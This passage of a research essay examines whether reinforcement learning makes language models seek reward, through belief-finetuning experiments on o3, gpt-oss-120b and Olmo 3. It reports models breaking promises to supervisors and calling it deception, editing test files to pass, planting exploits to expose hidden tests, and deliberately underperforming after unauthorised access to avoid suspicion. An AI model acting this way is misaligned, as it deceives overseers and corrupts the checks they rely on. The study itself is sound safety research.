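The researchers instead used synthetic document finetuning, which means training a model a little further on invented documents that treat some claim as true. They generated about 4,600 documents for each claim, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on that information, because the trained model might then have copied the behaviour.

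Most of the claims were about trivial points of programming style: whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a list comprehension, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors gracefully or stop at once. None of these choices has a right answer, so a model has little reason to switch except to suit somebody's preference.

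Even then, a switch doesn't have to mean reward-seeking, because a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference in early trials. After training on documents about a fictional EU law requiring comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions.

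The solution was to set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users instead would have a negative gap. The researchers used log-odds for averages over many tasks, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't get much closer to that limit. In this example, the log-odds gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3) − ln(0.4 / 0.6), or about 1.25.

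To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the authority each version was trained to please every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

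The researchers blame that model rather than the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and training it to please users had worked least well of the three kinds of training. Their explanation is plausible, but documents about graders might also be more persuasive than documents about users. Comparisons between checkpoints are safer because every checkpoint learns from the same documents, so a difference in persuasiveness can't by itself explain a rise from one checkpoint to the next.

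### How o3 changed during training

The researchers tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law in all six possible pairs. Each pair required three style choices and two opposite sets of beliefs, so they fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all.

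Each copy then worked through 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets also involved a moral problem, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, though only the style of the code counted. Averaged over all 14 sets, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly against each of the other three authorities. When two of those three conflicted, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the preference for one over the other changed comparatively little.

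This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become more obedient to any authority, but it doesn't rule out that they had become better at absorbing the documents. If a model slightly preferred the grader, learning the documents better would widen the gap, while a model with no preference between users and leadership would still show no gap. The researchers examined this explanation, and also whether longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to remember the documents, and concluded that neither adequately explains the rise.

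The rise also varied by task. It was large and nearly continuous on short Python tasks and on a set called Broken Promises Coding. It was smaller on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma and on realistic programming exercises, and for some pairs of authorities it was uncertain or slightly reversed. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that models may recall the documents less often on these tasks. If reward-seeking is a general motive, we would expect to see it in realistic exercises too, so the weaker results there leave a gap in the evidence.

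A second experiment tested a more important choice than which quotation marks to use. In Broken Promises Coding, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

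| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The late checkpoint could be very honest, but mostly when it expected the grader to reward honesty. The same pattern appeared on another test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

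Before learning from any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. It may have already expected graders to reward finished tasks, which would be sensible after so much training on tasks with tests. By contrast, both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less after learning from the documents than before. The researchers suspect that documents about honesty made any model think about honesty more, whichever authority wanted honesty.

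In a transcript the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then works out that the honest answer would fail the unit tests, and decides to make the promise and break it, a plan it describes as deception.

Written reasoning of this kind didn't increase in the same way, however. On tests that described graders in the prompt, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned about graders in about 30% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in about 40%. These figures are less reliable, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down and may recognize that a prompt is a test. Still, the evidence that reward-seeking rose comes from the fine-tuned copies, so anyone who distrusts that method has much less reason to believe it rose.

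Anthropic has seen a related change in Claude Fable 5. According to Apollo Research, the model's internal activity increasingly distinguished between easy and hard to exploit environments over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Unless the suppression also damaged some other ability, this suggests that thinking about the grader was helping the model to score well, as the argument from intensity requires. The result doesn't measure reward-seeking, though, because an honest agent can also know about its grader.

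The o3 results come from a single training run of one model family. OpenAI also added safety training between the late checkpoint and release, so the o3 that people used was a different model. It's unclear how much the safety training reduced reward-seeking and how much it only hid it.

### Is reward the end or the means?

An agent that breaks its promise in order to satisfy the grader may want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as influence after release. The experiment can't distinguish these motives, because both make behaviour depend on what the grader rewards. They would lead to different behaviour if graders lost their power over the agent, because an agent that used approval as a means would then have no reason to keep earning it.

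Turner's reply to the evidence from reward hacking also applies here. Finding an unintended solution is different from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. The two are easy to confuse because researchers have called both "reward hacking" since 2016.

Turner is also wary of relying on what models write in their reasoning. If a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it may value reward for its own sake or want it as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating how AI systems in its pretraining text talk about reward.

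The belief experiment avoids much of this problem because it changes what the model believes and measures what the model does. But it still falls short of what Turner would count as proof. Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a system that meets two conditions. When the system can either get reward or finish the task, but not both, it must choose reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. It must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns it.

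The promise test didn't make the late o3 checkpoint choose between satisfying the grader and finishing the coding task, because breaking the promise did both. The model only had to give up honesty. A closer case is a transcript in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. It failed a trivial task to satisfy the grader, but one selected transcript can't show how often this happens.

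Turner also suggests a cause of reward-seeking that has little to do with intensity. Pretraining text contains many claims that clever AI systems try to get as much reward as possible. A model might learn this stereotype, come to see itself as a clever AI system, and act accordingly. If that happened to o3, reinforcement learning may have increased reward-seeking partly by making the model more capable and more aware of what it was. Repeating the experiment on a model whose pretraining text never mentioned reinforcement learning would help to test this, though training such a model would be expensive.

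### Training on tests that a model can cheat

Another comparison used two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. Redwood trained them on coding tasks with unit tests, and they learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Apollo Research then gave each model short Python tasks and measured how strongly its use of comprehensions followed the grader's preference.

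The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood Research had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

The documents in the experiment never mentioned editing test files. Learning only that trick would not make a model more responsive to a grader's preferences about quotation marks or lists. The larger gaps therefore suggest that training on one way to cheat led to a broader tendency to pursue what the grader rewards, at least in gpt-oss-120b. This is evidence against the idea that a few flawed graders will produce only narrow habits.

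It is weaker evidence about the amount of training. The hacking models had more reinforcement learning than the originals, but they also trained on tests they could cheat. Separating the two effects would require a third copy, trained for just as long on tests it couldn't edit. If its gap stayed at 33 points, the flaw in the tests would be responsible for the hacking models' increase. If its gap also rose, more reinforcement learning might make models more reward-seeking even with careful grading.

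The starting model also seems to matter. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to hack these very slowly through reinforcement learning unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others. The gpt-oss models became more likely to use the new exploits, while the Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to hack.

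This fits the toy model, in which the outcome depended on the starting odds as much as on the number of updates. The original gpt-oss-120b leaned further towards the grader than Kimi K2.5 and moved further when training rewarded cheating. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the documents were about OpenAI, which may have made them more relevant to a model OpenAI had trained.

### The replication on Olmo 3

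Olmo 3 is a good model for repeating the o3 experiment because its developer has published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. An attempt made during a course in AI safety research didn't find the effect (vigji, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). The code, the documents and all the models' answers are public, so others can check the result.

The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning didn't make Olmo more reward-seeking. If so, the effect isn't universal, but that wouldn't contradict the result for o3, because the models and their training differ in several ways.

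The amount of training is probably one of them. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for o3, but the original run for the larger Olmo model had only 750 updates. In the first version of the toy model, each update adds 0.001 to the log-odds of the reward-aimed policy, so 750 updates would multiply its odds by about 2.1. Odds of 1 to 10,000 would rise to about 1 to 4,700, and no test of behaviour would detect the change. Olmo's extended run was several times longer, but with these invented figures even 3,750 updates would multiply the odds by only about 43 and still leave the policy rare.

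We would therefore expect a null result from a short run if the argument from intensity is wrong, but also if it is right and aiming at reward has only a small advantage. Testing checkpoints from a much longer run would help to decide between these explanations.

The kind of training differed too. The o3 run focused on capabilities, while Olmo's mixed mathematics and coding with instruction following and general chat. Olmo is also a less capable model, and may be worse at connecting a document about graders with the task it is given.

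That last possibility would affect the measurement even if Olmo were a reward-seeker. Apollo Research had to revise its documents and training method many times before the experiment worked reliably. In early versions, models could answer direct questions about what the grader would reward but often failed to use this knowledge when they wrote code. Apollo warns that finding nothing in a new model could mean either that the model lacks the motive or that the method has failed.

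A replication also needs enough data to detect the effect, and how much it needs depends heavily on the effect's size. In the promise test, the gap grew by 62 points between the early and late checkpoints. Suppose a replication also has four groups of attempts, one for each combination of two beliefs and two checkpoints, and that about half the attempts in each group show the behaviour. The standard error of the change in the gap is then about 1 / √*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts in each group. A researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a change that is about 2.8 times the standard error.

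| Change in the gap | Example of a change this size | Attempts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 62 points | o3, early to late, promise test | about 20 |
| 53 points | gpt-oss-120b, original to reward hacker | about 28 |
| 13 points | Kimi K2.5, original to reward hacker | about 460 |

So even a small project would almost certainly detect a change like o3's, but it could easily miss one like Kimi's. These numbers are also too optimistic, because they include only the chance variation between attempts. Two copies of a model can learn the same documents slightly differently, and running more attempts with the same two copies won't average out that difference. A researcher would have to fine-tune several copies for each belief, which takes much more compute than running extra attempts.

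The extended version of the larger Olmo 3 model differs from the original only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that this extra training roughly doubled how often the model remarked that someone might be evaluating it. A model that notices tests is better able to seek reward, but it may also just mention the test without changing its behavior.

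These remarks were almost absent during pretraining, at around 1%, and became substantially more common when the model learned to imitate example answers. They then fell sharply when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. If reward-seeking behaves similarly, the number of reinforcement learning updates won't predict it very well, because other stages of training can raise or lower the level at which those updates begin.

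### Which pressures make a trait more common?

Even a clear rise in reward-seeking wouldn't show what caused it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for finding such causes, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers have verified it on several training set-ups and models. They hope it will replace mostly qualitative arguments and help developers address the cause of a bad trait instead of its symptoms.

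The mathematics of such pressures is easiest to see in a separate work from the University of Cambridge. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology also describes how traits change during reinforcement learning. In biology, the equation relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait goes together with having more offspring. In training, a model's possible answers take the place of organisms, and an answer becomes more common when an update raises its probability. For a trait of a finished answer, the equation reduces to

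change in the trait's frequency = Cov(*w*, *z*)

*z* is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the factor by which the update multiplies the answer's probability. The covariance, Cov, is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the separate averages of *w* and *z*. It is positive when answers with the trait tend to gain probability. The full equation has a second term for traits that change between parents and offspring. That term is zero here because a finished text keeps its traits.

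Suppose half of the coding agent's attempts at the date function are careful and pass 40% of the time, while the rest are careless and pass 10% of the time. Remarks about the grader don't affect whether an attempt passes, but they are more common in careful attempts.

| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a remark about the grader | 30% | 40% |
| Careful, without one | 20% | 40% |
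| Careless, with a remark about the grader | 10% | 10% |
| Careless, without one | 40% | 10% |

The 40% of attempts that include a remark about the grader pass 32.5% of the time, and the rest pass 20% of the time. Suppose an update multiplies each attempt's probability by 1 + 0.1 × (its reward − the average reward of 0.25). The share of attempts with a remark then rises by 0.1 times the covariance between reward and remarks, which is 0.1 × (0.13 − 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.003, bringing it to 40.3%. With enough updates, it reaches 60%.

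The share of attempts containing the remark stops rising at 60%, because by then all attempts are careful and 60% of careful attempts contain it. The remark has become more common only because it accompanied something useful. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. Their equation closely predicted how such traits changed in language models trained with GRPO. If the remark itself had raised the pass rate, training would have kept favouring it after every attempt was careful.

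Reward-seeking may have grown in o3 because aiming at the grader earned more reward, as in the argument from intensity. Or it may have grown alongside another habit that earned more reward, such as paying close attention to what a task requires. In that case, reward-seeking might level off while the model was still far from a thorough reward-seeker, and developers might be able to separate the two habits by changing the tasks.

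Reward-seeking is hard to analyse this way, though. A single attempt can show whether a model remarks on the grader, but not how it would behave if it believed something different, which is what the belief experiment measures. Researchers would need either a substitute that is visible in a single attempt or many more fine-tuned copies.

### Evidence from cheating

Other tests have found models targeting the people or systems that check their work. Apollo Research cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

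In the other case, from Anthropic, the model Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model took into account that someone might check its work, but one case can't show whether it was seeking the score or only trying to avoid getting caught.

Counting how often models cheat wouldn't measure reward-seeking either. A reward-seeker may stop cheating wherever it expects to get caught, much as the late o3 checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An agent that doesn't care about the grader can also cheat out of habit. To measure reward-seeking in these models, researchers would have to change the models' beliefs about the grader and see whether they cheated more or less.
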